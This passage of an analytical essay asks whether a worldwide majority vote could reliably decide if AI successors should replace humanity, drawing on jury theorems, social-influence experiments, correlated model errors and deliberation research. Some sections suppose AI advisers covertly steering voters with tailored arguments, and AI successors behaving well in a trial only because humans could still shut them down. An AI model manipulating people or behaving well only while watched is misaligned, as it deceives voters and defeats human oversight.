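If p is the voters' competence, each yes vote multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p) and each no vote divides them by the same number, so a yes and a no cancel. For a given competence and lead, the number of voters and the winning share don't affect how much the vote changes the odds. *On the significance of the absolute margin* (List 2004) examines this result, which comes from a formula of Condorcet's.

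Suppose p is 0.51 and we thought both answers equally likely before the vote. A lead of 100 votes multiplies the odds by about 55, so we should be about 98% confident that the winning side is right. The same is true whether 100 people vote unanimously, 10,000 people split 5,050 to 4,950, or four billion people vote and one side wins by 100.

A lead of 100 votes among four billion is not close to proof that the winning side is right, although the formula gives that a 98% probability. With p at 0.51, the correct side should win by about 80 million votes, and chance typically shifts that margin by only about 63,000. A lead of 100 would be almost impossible whichever side was right. The formula gives 98% because it compares only those two explanations, and the result is less improbable if the winning side is right. Anyone who saw such a result should reject the formula's assumptions.

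A unanimous vote of 100 people would also be suspicious. If each independently had a 51% chance of being right, the chance of them all agreeing would be less than one in a billion billion billion. We would conclude that they had copied one another or relied on the same source.

Votes would still have a common cause if p varied between questions instead of always being 0.51. Voters might be at 0.5 on the question that split the world evenly and much higher on the question that everyone agreed about, but whatever changed the whole electorate's competence would be a common cause of their votes. We could treat the votes as independent once we knew p for the question at hand, but not while we were still unsure whether it was above or below 1/2.

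The absolute-margin result is also a problem for rules that require a two-thirds majority. With p at 0.51, a vote of 67 to 33 should make us about 80% confident, while a vote of 5,200 to 4,800 should make us practically certain. A two-thirds rule accepts the first vote and rejects the second, even though the second is stronger evidence. List argues that if the classical model is right, a special majority should require a particular lead rather than a particular proportion. He adds that we can resist these results by dropping the assumption that voters are equally competent whichever answer is correct.

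Dropping it can even make a losing vote count as evidence for a proposition. In the earlier example with three claims, a true proposition got 21.6% of the vote and a false one got at most 14.4%. If we knew how competent the voters were, a yes share of 20% would therefore be evidence that the proposition was true.

### How far a yes vote should move us

In the example with an accuracy ceiling of 0.7, a small lead already provides nearly all the support that a vote can give when voters share evidence. If the ceiling is the same whether the successor future would be better or worse, a lead of ten votes multiplies the odds by about 2.26, while a lead of a billion multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

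| Chance that the successor future is better, before the vote | After a yes majority | After a no majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

So someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the successor future would be better should raise this to only about 37% after a worldwide yes vote, and she can reasonably still think the majority is probably wrong. A successionist who started at 80% should fall to about 63% after a no vote and can also keep her view. Repeating the referendum would barely change these figures if voters had the same evidence each time.

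The size of a majority becomes more informative if shared evidence varies in strength. Suppose competence is 0.9 with probability 0.3, 0.6 with probability 0.4, 0.4 with probability 0.25, and 0.1 with probability 0.05. The ceiling is still 0.7. But in a large electorate, a 90% majority is now six times as likely to be right as wrong, while a 60% majority is only 1.6 times as likely. This fits the ordinary view that a landslide means more than a narrow win, and that a landslide means about as much in a country of ten million as in one of a hundred million. It also gives some support to two-thirds rules, provided strongly misleading evidence is rarer than mildly misleading evidence.

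A yes vote might also be stronger evidence than a no vote. Suppose voters share an attachment to humanity, so that the majority is right 90% of the time if the successor future would be worse, but only 50% of the time if it would be better. A yes majority is then five times as likely if the successor future would be better (50% against 10%), so it raises a 20% prior that it would be better to about 56%. A no majority is weaker evidence, since it would occur half the time even if the successor future would be better. Successionists who complain of a bias towards humanity can fairly make this argument, as long as nothing has given voters a new bias in the other direction.

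### The cost of being wrong

Whether we should act on a probability depends on what we stand to gain or lose. Let P be the probability that the successor future would be better. If we bring it about, we gain G if we are right and lose L if we are wrong, compared with leaving humanity in place. Acting has the better expected result only if P × G is greater than (1 − P) × L, which means

$$P > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

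If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the bar is 0.5, so the successor future only has to be more likely than not to be better. The bar rises to 0.9 if the loss would be nine times the gain, and to 0.99 if it would be 99 times the gain.

If the ceiling is 70%, someone who started at even odds can be at most 70% confident after a yes vote, well short of 90%. Someone who started at 20% could reach 90% only if the ceiling were above about 97%. Shared evidence would then have to mislead the majority less than once in 37 times, on a question humanity has never faced before.

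A successionist may object that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. If trillions of successors could flourish for longer than humanity would have survived, G might be nine times L. The bar would then be 0.1, so even someone who thought the successor future was probably worse should be willing to bring it about. But an opponent can just as easily imagine trillions of future humans, which would make L enormous. Estimates of L and G are judgments about the value of the two futures, so the common causes that bias the vote are likely to bias them too.

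The formula also assumes we have to decide now. Humanity could wait and change its mind later, but if it let successors replace it, no humans would be left to reverse the decision. This is a reason to wait even when P is above the threshold.

Suppose P is 0.95 and L is nine times G. Acting now has an expected value of 0.95G − 0.05 × 9G = 0.5G. If we could wait and find out the truth, we would go ahead only if the successor future was better, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.95G minus the value lost to the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay loses more than 0.45G.

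Successionists can reply that delay does have drawbacks. If the successors' lives would be good, every year of waiting is a year of those lives lost. A war or an industrial collapse might also remove the chance to create them at all. A comparison that left out these drawbacks would be biased towards humanity.

The losses from delay may be fairly small. If the successors' civilisation would last a million years, a century's delay would lose about a ten-thousandth of that time. If there were also a 0.1% chance each year of permanently losing the ability to create successors, the chance over a century would be about 9.5%. The expected loss would then be about 0.09G, well below 0.45G. The annual chance would have to exceed about 0.64% before this risk alone made acting immediately better than waiting.

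This calculation assumes that a century of waiting would reveal the truth. Research might show which machines are conscious, or people might live alongside AI systems long enough to learn what the systems' lives are like. If we would know no more after a century than we do now, the delay would bring a loss and no benefit, so someone who was 95% confident would have no reason to wait.

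## Why judgments about AI successors would not be independent

The maximum accuracy of a vote on AI successors would depend on the influences many voters share. Voters would listen to one another, learn about AI from a few sources, and sometimes ask AI systems for advice.

### How people change one another's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times, earning money for each answer within 40% of the truth. Between attempts, students saw nobody else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on two others, and all 12 answers on the last two.

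Seeing other people's answers made the students' guesses much more alike and made the students more confident, but it didn't make the groups significantly more accurate. The guesses also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range, which made the range a worse guide to the truth.

The participants in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues had never discussed the answers with one another, and they gained nothing by agreeing. The researchers suspect that people follow one another even more on matters of opinion, which have no predefined correct answer. They didn't test this, but if they are right, people would follow one another more on much of the question about AI successors.

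The students did learn something from one another. Page's identity implies that if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate.

Whole groups can improve too. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,360 people online to make estimates from pictures, such as how many sweets were in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of connections, and others in networks of 40 in which one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. Everyone in a network guessed once alone, then revised the guess twice after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to.

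In the equal networks, the error of the average member fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People whose first guesses were good tended to change them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. People in a control group revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's. They improved individually by only 3%, and their group average didn't improve.

In the networks with a central person, the error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

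### When influence helps

The difference between these results seems to depend largely on how concentrated influence is. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. It also matters whether the people who are right stick to their estimates, as they did in the equal networks. However, a later experiment with financial forecasts found that individuals became more accurate while the group's average did not improve.

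Concentrated influence sometimes helps a group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that groups with concentrated influence did better when a few people's first guesses were far too high. Those guesses distort a simple average, but an influential person picked at random is unlikely to have made one. This advantage largely disappears in a yes-or-no vote, because someone with an extreme opinion still gets only one vote.

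*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) models people as particles that pull on one another, and concludes that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd was to begin with. In the experiments in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a group's final accuracy depended strongly on whether the question was "tricky", meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently and wrongly. People who had admitted to being undecided did most of the learning. The question about AI successors could well be tricky, since people may feel sure, without good evidence, that a fluent machine is conscious or that no machine could be.

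Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) found in *The Crowd Classification Problem* that when people discuss a yes-or-no question, the side that starts with more support usually gains more, whether or not it is right. People in the minority are more likely to see a reason to switch. This can happen even when everyone exchanges numerical estimates before voting and the estimates become more accurate.

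Suppose the successor future would be 1 point better than the human one, and five voters each estimate its value, then move their estimates halfway towards the group's average.

| Voter | Estimate before talking | Estimate after talking |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −4.2 |
| B | −5 | −3.7 |
| C | −4 | −3.2 |
| D | +1 | −0.7 |
| E | +2 | −0.2 |
| Average | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The average hasn't changed, and the members' average squared error has fallen from 22.2 to 14.2. But the wrong majority has grown from 3–2 to 5–0 against the successors, and it now includes D, who had the value exactly right.

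This weakens the earlier reason for trusting landslides more than narrow wins. If polls show 60% of people against AI successors, and over the next year people move toward the majority view because of those polls, a final vote of 80% against may add little evidence beyond the first poll.

A minority can still win people over if its members are influential enough. In the model that Becker, Guilbeault and Smith use, discussion favours the larger side unless the average member of the smaller side is more influential by a factor greater than the ratio of the two sides' sizes. If 90% of people oppose AI successors, the average supporter would need more than nine times the influence of the average opponent. A few supporters with audiences of millions could raise the average that far.

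### A small stock of shared evidence

People who never discuss AI with one another may still have learned about it from the same places. A few companies build the most capable systems, and most people know them through the same products and public demonstrations. When a Google engineer said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, newspapers in many countries reported on the same few conversations. Readers in Brazil and Japan could then form opinions that seemed unrelated but depended on what one man chose to publish.

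Films may have a similar effect. Many people have watched robots turn on their makers or fall in love with them, and screenwriters choose these plots because they make good stories. Religious and political traditions also influence many people at once. A church that teaches that only God can give a being a soul might lead hundreds of millions of members to vote no, and a movement that sees technological progress as humanity's purpose might lead its followers to vote yes.

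As the last section explained, a majority's accuracy depends on how many independent sources the voters' opinions come from. With five sources that have equal followings and are each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 68% of the time, even if four billion people voted.

The sources may not be independent of one another either. Braha and de Aguiar describe informational cascades, in which people who decide one after another have good reason to ignore their own evidence. Suppose public figures declare for or against AI successors in turn, and each has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even if her own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand more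 declarations would add no information. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels and the process starts again. The public figures eventually settle on the right side about 69% of the time.

Something similar could happen with open letters. Later signatories of the statement against superintelligence could see that leading researchers had already signed, so we can't count every signature as a separate assessment of the evidence.

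### Why successionist ideas might spread

Opponents of successionism have suggested that it would appeal to some people whether or not it was true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could escape human control, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing both that they are good and that their work may end humanity is uncomfortable. They can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the risk is small, that careful people should build the technology before careless ones do, or that replacing humanity would be good. The last belief lets them see themselves as heroes even if their work does end humanity.

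On this account, the ideology can arise without anyone designing it. People combine familiar ideas, such as that humans are cruel and destructive, that we should extend moral concern to new kinds of beings, and that nobody can stop the course of history. They repeat the combinations that relieve the most discomfort. These combinations may also help people cope with sadness about becoming obsolete.

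This is plausible, but it probably explains the views of only a small group. Most voters don't build AI, so they have no guilt about it to relieve. Some people who do build it may never have taken the danger seriously enough to be troubled by it, and some successionists have no connection to the industry. The explanation matters more for how public opinion forms, because people who work on AI give many of the interviews and write many of the essays that everyone else learns from.

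The explanation also can't show that successionism is false. A comforting belief can be true, and someone may have adopted it after careful thought. But the explanation does give us a reason to give less weight to agreement among people in the same industry, since their work may have made the view attractive to them whether or not it is correct.

The same is true of opposition to successionism. People are flattered to hear that their own species is irreplaceable. Loyalty to one's own group and anger at people who seem to threaten it both spread easily, and some opponents have openly drafted slogans with this in mind. Even a belief in certain doom can be comforting, because a person who expects the worst has no more bad news to fear and may enjoy feeling that she understands something others have missed.

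So neither side can discredit the other just by explaining why its ideas are catchy. But if attachment to humanity is a bias, it would shift far more votes than career incentives would. Nearly everyone has some attachment to humanity, while perhaps a few hundred thousand people have careers that make successionism attractive.

Researchers could test the account by comparing people who know equally much about AI but have different stakes in it. If engineers become less successionist after they leave the industry, while their knowledge stays the same, comfort probably explains part of their earlier view. But people who leave may already have had doubts, so following the same people over several years would be better than comparing leavers with stayers once.

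### AI systems as advisers

Some voters would ask an AI system what to think, or at least ask it to explain the question. This could link the judgments of people who share no friends, newspapers or religion. The link would matter less if different systems made different mistakes, since voters who consulted one company's system could then offset the mistakes of those who consulted another's.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, even though three different companies built the models. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same internet text, had similar designs, and were trained on human feedback in similar ways. They also note signs that some answers were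 in the training data.

Forecasts can have highly correlated errors without any shared flaw. Suppose two people toss separate coins to decide whether to give each event a 30% or a 70% chance, and half of the events happen. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. So we can't tell from a correlation of 0.8 alone how much the models have in common.

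*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examines "monoculture", the tendency of separately built models to give the same outputs. It argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we should expect. Two models might often agree just because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

AI models could all give the same wrong answer about AI successors without copying one another, because the question may be hard in the same way for all of them. A vote by people who relied on them would be no more reliable than if the models had copied a single source. Suppose that voters divide evenly among 21 AI advisers, each right 60% of the time, and always follow their advice. If the advisers' errors are independent, the majority is right about 83% of the time. If all 21 always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and a voter who asks a second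 adviser learns nothing new.

People won't always follow the models' advice, and correlated errors in the models don't prove that users adopt those errors. But undecided people may be the most open to the advice, as they were in the experiments with tricky questions, and the American surveys suggest that many people would be undecided.

AI advisers could also make a shared influence on voters harder to detect. A television advertisement gives everyone the same argument, so an observer can see that it might have influenced them all. A chatbot might talk to one voter about her grandchildren and to another about animal suffering, yet lead both towards the same answer. The voters would then give different reasons for their votes and might seem to have decided independently.

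Even modest persuasion could decide the result. Suppose 52% of voters would reject AI successors, 40% of voters consult an AI system, and a change in how companies train these systems moves one in ten of those users from no to yes. The yes vote would rise from 48% to 52%, and AI successors would win.

### Candidates who advise the voters

An AI adviser on this question may be an early version of the beings whose worth is in dispute, and the company that trained it may profit if people think well of them. That is reason to be wary even without evidence that the AI has lied, just as we would be wary of a job applicant who briefed the whole hiring committee in private.

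We usually discount what an interested party says, but here we don't know in which direction. A company might want its systems to seem wise and lovable, which could help the case for successors. It might equally want them to seem harmless, and so train them to deny being conscious and to say that humans should stay in charge. Executives at several laboratories have publicly rejected handing control to AI, and they could train their products to agree.

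Users also affect which AI characters become common. Opponents of successionism report that some characters GPT-4o took on have led people to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. A character that claims to suffer may hold a user's attention longer than one that doesn't, so people may copy and share it more, whether or not the system feels anything.

These pressures make an AI system's testimony weak evidence about its own worth. If training would lead conscious and unconscious systems alike to deny being conscious 95% of the time, a denial is no evidence either way. The same is true of a claim to be conscious if companies train for that instead. Yet millions of voters might hear the same denial or claim, and a single decision about training could change what they all hear.

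A company could try to avoid this by training its systems to present both sides. That would be better than open campaigning, but someone would still have to choose which considerations to include. A balanced summary that covered only whether the successors would be happy, and not whether anyone had the right to create them, could steer every reader towards one way of seeing the question.

### Whether the influences would cancel

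A majority vote could still be reliable if the influences pushing people towards yes balanced those pushing them towards no. Films about lovable robots might offset films about murderous ones, for example. But when the voters who aren't swayed either way are only slightly better than chance, the influences have to cancel almost exactly.

Suppose that 60% of the electorate follows one of two opposed sources, and the other 40% are independent voters with a competence of 0.51. In a very large electorate, the majority is practically certain to be right if the two sources have equal followings, because the independent voters decide the result. But if the source that is wrong leads by more than 0.8 percentage points, say with 31% of the electorate against 29%, the majority will be wrong. If the independent voters have a competence of 0.6 instead, they can overcome a lead of up to 8 points. So cancellation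 protects the majority from error much better when independent voters are good judges.

Another reply is that a worldwide electorate contains many cultures with different religions, films and ideas about what has a mind. An influence confined to one country would then correlate only the votes cast there, which does little harm if the electorate is large enough. This works only if there are many such cultures and none is too large. If two cultural blocs each contained 30% of the voters and four others each contained 10%, and each bloc voted as one, the result would vary about as much as a vote among four or five independent people. Voters everywhere would also share some influences, including the most popular AI products and whatever attachment to humanity people are born with.

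Even partial cultural differences can make a combined vote more accurate. If a tradition in one region made people too quick to see minds in machines, and one elsewhere made people too slow, a combined vote could be better than either region's vote. But we would need to know how the errors differ, because two cultures can have very different beliefs and still make the same mistake.

The best reply is that judgments can be reliable without being independent. The same body of research has convinced nearly everyone that smoking causes cancer, and that research is good. If a convincing theory of consciousness led people to agree about machines, we should be pleased that they had a common source. Discussion can help too. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* cites studies in which networks without dominant members reduced political polarisation and people's biases about climate change and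 immigration.

To judge whether agreement is good evidence for a claim, we can ask whether people would still have agreed on it if it were false. If smoking were harmless, the research would have shown that, and most people would now believe it. But a chatbot trained to speak warmly about its feelings would persuade people that it had feelings whether or not it did. Much of what the public now sees of AI seems closer to the chatbot than to the research on smoking.

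### What we would need to measure

The result of a referendum can't show how correlated the votes were. To study this, researchers could randomly divide people into, say, 50 groups of 1,000, give each group a different mixture of news reports about AI, expert opinions and conversations with AI systems, and ask everyone the ballot question. If the groups' yes shares differed only by the one or two percentage points expected from chance, the information would have had little effect.

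If the true yes shares typically varied by nine points, the votes of two people with the same information would have a covariance of about 0.008, roughly the same as in the earlier example with a 70% ceiling. This experiment would measure only the effect of the information the researchers chose, so they would also need records of what people watch and read, and which AI systems they consult.

Researchers could study social influence by repeating the Zurich experiment with questions about AI successors. They would record each person's private answer, show some participants the answers of others, and see whether the initial majority grew. In a separate test, people could discuss the same question with different AI systems. If users of every system moved in the same direction, having a choice of systems would do little to make their judgments independent.

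None of this would show whether the shared influences were misleading. Researchers could check whether people who use the same sources make the same mistakes when forecasting AI, but those people might forecast well and still share a mistake about what a future full of machines would be worth.

The studies described here measured parts of the problem, but none measured how correlated people's judgments about AI successors are. Lorenz and colleagues used factual questions about Switzerland, the network experiments used pictures, and the comparison of language models used forecasts. The American surveys recorded people's opinions about AI but not where those opinions came from.

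## Deliberation, diversity and trial and error as other routes to a right answer

The jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, but people judging AI successors would share too many influences for that. Some defenders of democracy argue instead that people who think differently can together solve problems that the most capable of them could not solve alone, that discussion improves people's judgment, or that democracies notice and correct their mistakes.

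### How diversity can beat ability

Scott Page, whose mathematical identity explains why average guesses do well, also reported with Lu Hong that a randomly selected team can do better than a team of the best individuals (*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, 2004). People usually call this result "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, a problem has many possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from one solution and either moves to a better one or stays put. In a team, the first solver goes as far as she can, the next continues from there, and they keep taking turns until nobody can find an improvement.

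Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point, with values rescaled to a maximum of 100.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25 | b | a | b |
| b | 50 | b | c | b |
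| c | 75 | d | c | c |
| d | 100 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, reaching an average value of 75 across the four starting points, while the others reach about 69. But if she starts at a, she gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and Solver 1 can then finish by moving from c to d. Two copies of Solver 1 would both stay at b.

Hong and Page's theorem depends on these conditions:

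- All solvers value the solutions in the same way, and no two solutions are equally good.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Each solver working alone sometimes misses the best solution.
- Whenever a team has not yet reached the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on what it has.
- One solver is better on average than any other, and several copies of a solver achieve no more than one.

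Suppose we draw solvers at random from such a pool and can draw the same solver any number of times. Then, with probability 1, there are team sizes at which a random team outperforms a team of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger draw.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three different numbers between 1 and 12. It checked the solutions that many places ahead and moved to one if its value was higher. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best individual solvers, and the random team did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best individuals tended to have the same numbers, so they got stuck in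 the same places.

### From the theorem to democracy

Hélène Landemore bases much of her defence of collective intelligence on this theorem. She argues that differences in how a group's members see problems matter more than their ability. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can choose in advance the people whose ways of thinking it will need. The easiest way to get enough variety is to include everyone. She would replace elected representatives with randomly selected citizens and make more use of simple majority votes.

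In her argument, a group gets to the right answer mostly through discussion, before anyone votes. She doesn't worry much about ignorant participants because she thinks good discussion filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed person will at most delay the conclusion.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, a team picked by fifty throws almost certainly includes all six, so by assumption it always finds the best solution. A pool picked by ten thousand throws contains far more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the fifty best are all copies of her, and by assumption they sometimes fail. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers with one solver. It has no bearing on an employer choosing between real applicants,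 because each applicant is a different person.

Thompson also found that the published theorem could fail if two solutions were equally good, which is why the list above rules this out. She also questioned whether diversity explained the simulation. When she chose teams whose numbers differed as much as possible, they did worse than the median random team, so she credited randomness instead.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Daniel Kuehn calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but thinks political theorists should take her point about randomness seriously. Daniel Singer defends the original interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and argues that we need to be clearer about how we measure diversity. Grim and colleagues side with him on this, since some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

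But Grim and colleagues also found a more serious problem with using the result against experts. When the values of solutions are completely random, a solver who does best on one problem will probably do badly on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Real experts do well on new problems of the same kind. When Grim and colleagues changed the simulation so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, some solvers also did well on new problems, and teams of them typically beat more diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that we can't use Hong and Page's models to work out when.

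Romaniega disputes Landemore's claim about uninformed voices. The theorem assumes that nobody makes a solution worse. Suppose we add a fourth solver to the example who mistakenly moves from c back to b. If the team starts at a and takes turns in the order 1, 2, 4, it will alternate between b and c for ever. Including everyone can therefore prevent a group from finding an answer it would otherwise have found. Romaniega adds that the theorem's assumptions imply that discussion always ends in unanimity, which Landemore herself says is rare.

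Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, treats diversity as independence from an opinion leader instead of using the relay model. One option is correct, and voters may approve several. Suppose voters are 20 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any other, and follow the leader 10% of the time. By Karge's formula, reducing that 10% to 2.5% improves the group's guaranteed accuracy about as much as raising the 20-point advantage to 30 points. The formula can therefore measure the value of diversity, but only when the voters are already competent.

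### Searching for an answer nobody can check

The relay works because each solver recognises an improvement when she sees it, which is possible with many real problems. A programmer may search for a bug for a week, but once a colleague points to the faulty line, she can fix it, run the program and see that it works.

We can't test an answer about AI successors by trial and error, because nobody can run the futures with and without them and compare the two. *The more the merrier?*, an experimental study of group decisions, suggests that large groups might not be preferable on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate.

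Voters also don't share a measure of success. Romaniega notes that political philosophers such as John Rawls and Gerald Gaus expect reasonable people to hold different values, and that Gaus saw no reason to think they would all favour the same proposal. Suppose Ana values happiness wherever it occurs and Ben values the human tradition. Given a plan in which people and machines share the future, Ana would add more machines and Ben would remove them. Each change would improve the plan by the standard of the person making it, so they would keep undoing each other's work indefinitely.

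A moral realist could reply that a correct measure exists and that Ana or Ben is wrong about what matters. That may be true, but the theorem requires the solvers to use the correct measure, and Ana and Ben could still undo each other's changes as long as they disagree about what it is.

The theorem also requires that someone in the group can always improve on a wrong answer. People vary a great deal, but they might all share a blind spot about non-human minds. If so, four billion people would get stuck on the same wrong answer as nine.

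Hong and Page's result may be more useful before anyone writes the ballot. A yes-or-no question leaves nothing to search for, but people and AI systems might live together in many different ways. A nurse, a farmer and a monk might each think of an arrangement that the engineers had missed, and one of these could be better than either option on the ballot.

### What discussion does to a vote

Discussion can improve people's judgment in ways that voting alone cannot. One person may know how chatbots learn to talk about pain, and another may have cared for a relative who could no longer speak. After talking to each other, they would be less likely to judge whether something has a mind by how fluently it speaks.

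But people who have talked are also more likely to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation immediately makes people causally dependent on one another, even if they later vote in secret. If a bad argument persuades the group, even a careful and honest discussion will have spread an error.

Suppose independent voters start with a competence of 0.55 and then discuss the question. In 80% of cases the discussion raises everyone's competence to 0.75, and in 20% it lowers it to 0.35. Average competence rises to 0.67, but the effect on the majority's accuracy depends on how many people vote.

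| Voters | Majority correct without discussion | Majority correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | 0.80 |

A small committee should discuss a question before voting on it, but discussion makes a group of 1,001 voters less likely to reach the right answer, because they would almost certainly have reached it by voting independently.

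This comparison makes voting without discussion look better than it is, though, because people voting on AI successors would share sources and biases even if they never discussed the question. If shared evidence already limited their accuracy to 70%, a discussion that raised the limit to 80% would help an electorate of any size.

We could also have several assemblies discuss the question separately. If five assemblies each had an independent 80% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority of the five would be right about 94% of the time. The assemblies would need different briefings and speakers, or they would make the same mistakes.

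### A deliberative poll on AI

A deliberative poll is an organised version of such a discussion. Organisers select people at random, bring together those with differing views for structured discussions, and ask for their opinions before and after.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation held in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared the results with those of control groups. The participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers. The law doesn't cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and nobody asked the participants whether machines should replace humanity.

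Earlier deliberative polls on AI have made participants more optimistic about it. Stanford's lab also ran one with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI chatbots and how human-like they should be. If deliberation about AI successors had a similar effect, an assembly might favour them more than the public does.

If people become more favourable to AI after deliberating, successionists should not treat that as a sign that they are right. A control group can show that the deliberation changed people's minds, because news events would have affected both groups, but it can't show that people moved towards the truth. The participants may have corrected exaggerated fears, or they may have spent a weekend listening to confident experts who like technology.

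*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the more support participants in these discussions expressed for a proposal, the more their group's opinion moved towards it, and that this connection was stronger when they justified their statements well. This is encouraging, since people who were only following the crowd would have no reason to respond to the quality of a justification. But well-justified statements can support false conclusions, especially when everyone starts from the same false premise. The connection was not stronger when the arguments were new, which is a little surprising if people benefit from deliberation mainly by hearing things they didn't know.

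Researchers could test whether deliberation improves accuracy by giving assemblies questions with known answers, including some that most people confidently get wrong at first. If discussion usually moved people towards the right answer even on those, we would have some reason to trust it on other questions, though less on questions of value.

### Anderson and democracy as experiment

In 2006 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared Condorcet's theorem and Hong and Page's theorem with a model of democracy from the American philosopher John Dewey. Grim and colleagues quote her as taking Hong and Page's theorem to show that diverse non-experts can outdo experts on many problems. But she preferred Dewey's model because it accounts for how voting and discussion affect each other, and for what people learn after a decision.

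On this account, a policy is an experiment. For example, a council bans cars from the town centre. Shopkeepers find that deliveries arrive late, wheelchair users find that they can't reach the chemist, and parents find that their children can walk to school alone. None of them could have known all of this beforehand. They complain, protest or vote the council out, and the next council keeps the ban but lets in delivery vans and disabled drivers.

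In Anderson's case study, community forestry groups in South Asia made worse decisions because they suppressed women's participation. A vote among the men could have been fair to each of them and still have left out what the women knew.

People who keep disagreeing after a vote play an important role on this account. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* argues that epistemic democrats who focus on correct results tend to treat persistent dissent as error, when it may shed light on things nobody yet understands well. The losing side has a motive to look for faults that the winners would prefer to overlook.

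With feedback, voters also don't have to be very good at choosing correctly the first time. Suppose a majority chooses the better of two policies 60% of the time. At each later election, voters have a 50% chance of noticing and replacing a bad policy, and they never drop a good one. After five later elections, they will have the better policy about 99% of the time. If they also drop a good policy by mistake one time in ten, their long-run success rate is about 83%, still well above 60%.

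### When nobody is left to object

Replacing humanity would remove most of what makes trial and error work. If the majority had a 60% chance of being right, that chance would still be 60% after the time it takes to hold five elections, because there would be no human voters to hold them. The people with the strongest reason to report a mistake would be dead or powerless.

A successionist may answer that trial and error would continue after humanity, because AI successors might argue, hold elections, protest and correct their policies better than we do. They could then fix many faults in their own society, but not the mistake of having replaced us. Even if they regretted it and managed to create new humans from stored DNA, the people who had objected would still be gone.

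Dewey's idea of success makes this problem worse. He judged a decision by whether people were satisfied with its practical results when they reflected on them, not by whether voters had matched a fixed standard of correctness. After a replacement, humans would be gone, and only the successors could be satisfied or dissatisfied. Their makers might have designed them to be content with whatever they found, in which case their satisfaction would be very weak evidence that the decision was right.

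Part of Anderson's account still applies, because people could disagree openly before the decision and critics might find flaws in the plan in time to stop it. Voters could also study past decisions that looked wise and turned out badly. But they would still be trying to predict the result of the experiment, a task that Dewey's model was supposed to spare them.

### Taking it in steps

The natural reply is that nobody has to replace humanity all at once. We might begin by letting a thousand AI successors run an island for twenty years. We could then give them more land and responsibility if they did well, or stop if they did badly. Each step would be small enough to correct, and people could vote again after seeing the results.

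Trial and error is much better than a single irreversible vote. Observers could see whether AI successors kept their agreements, how they settled disputes and whether their human neighbours wanted them to stay. Some predictions on both sides would prove false. Voters would also get some practice at judging AI successors.

After a trial, people would still lack some of what they most need to know, including whether the successors were conscious. If the successors knew that humans could shut the trial down, they would have a reason to behave well that would disappear once humans lost that power. A trial under human control is therefore weak evidence of how the successors would behave without it, and more trials of the same kind would not remove the problem.

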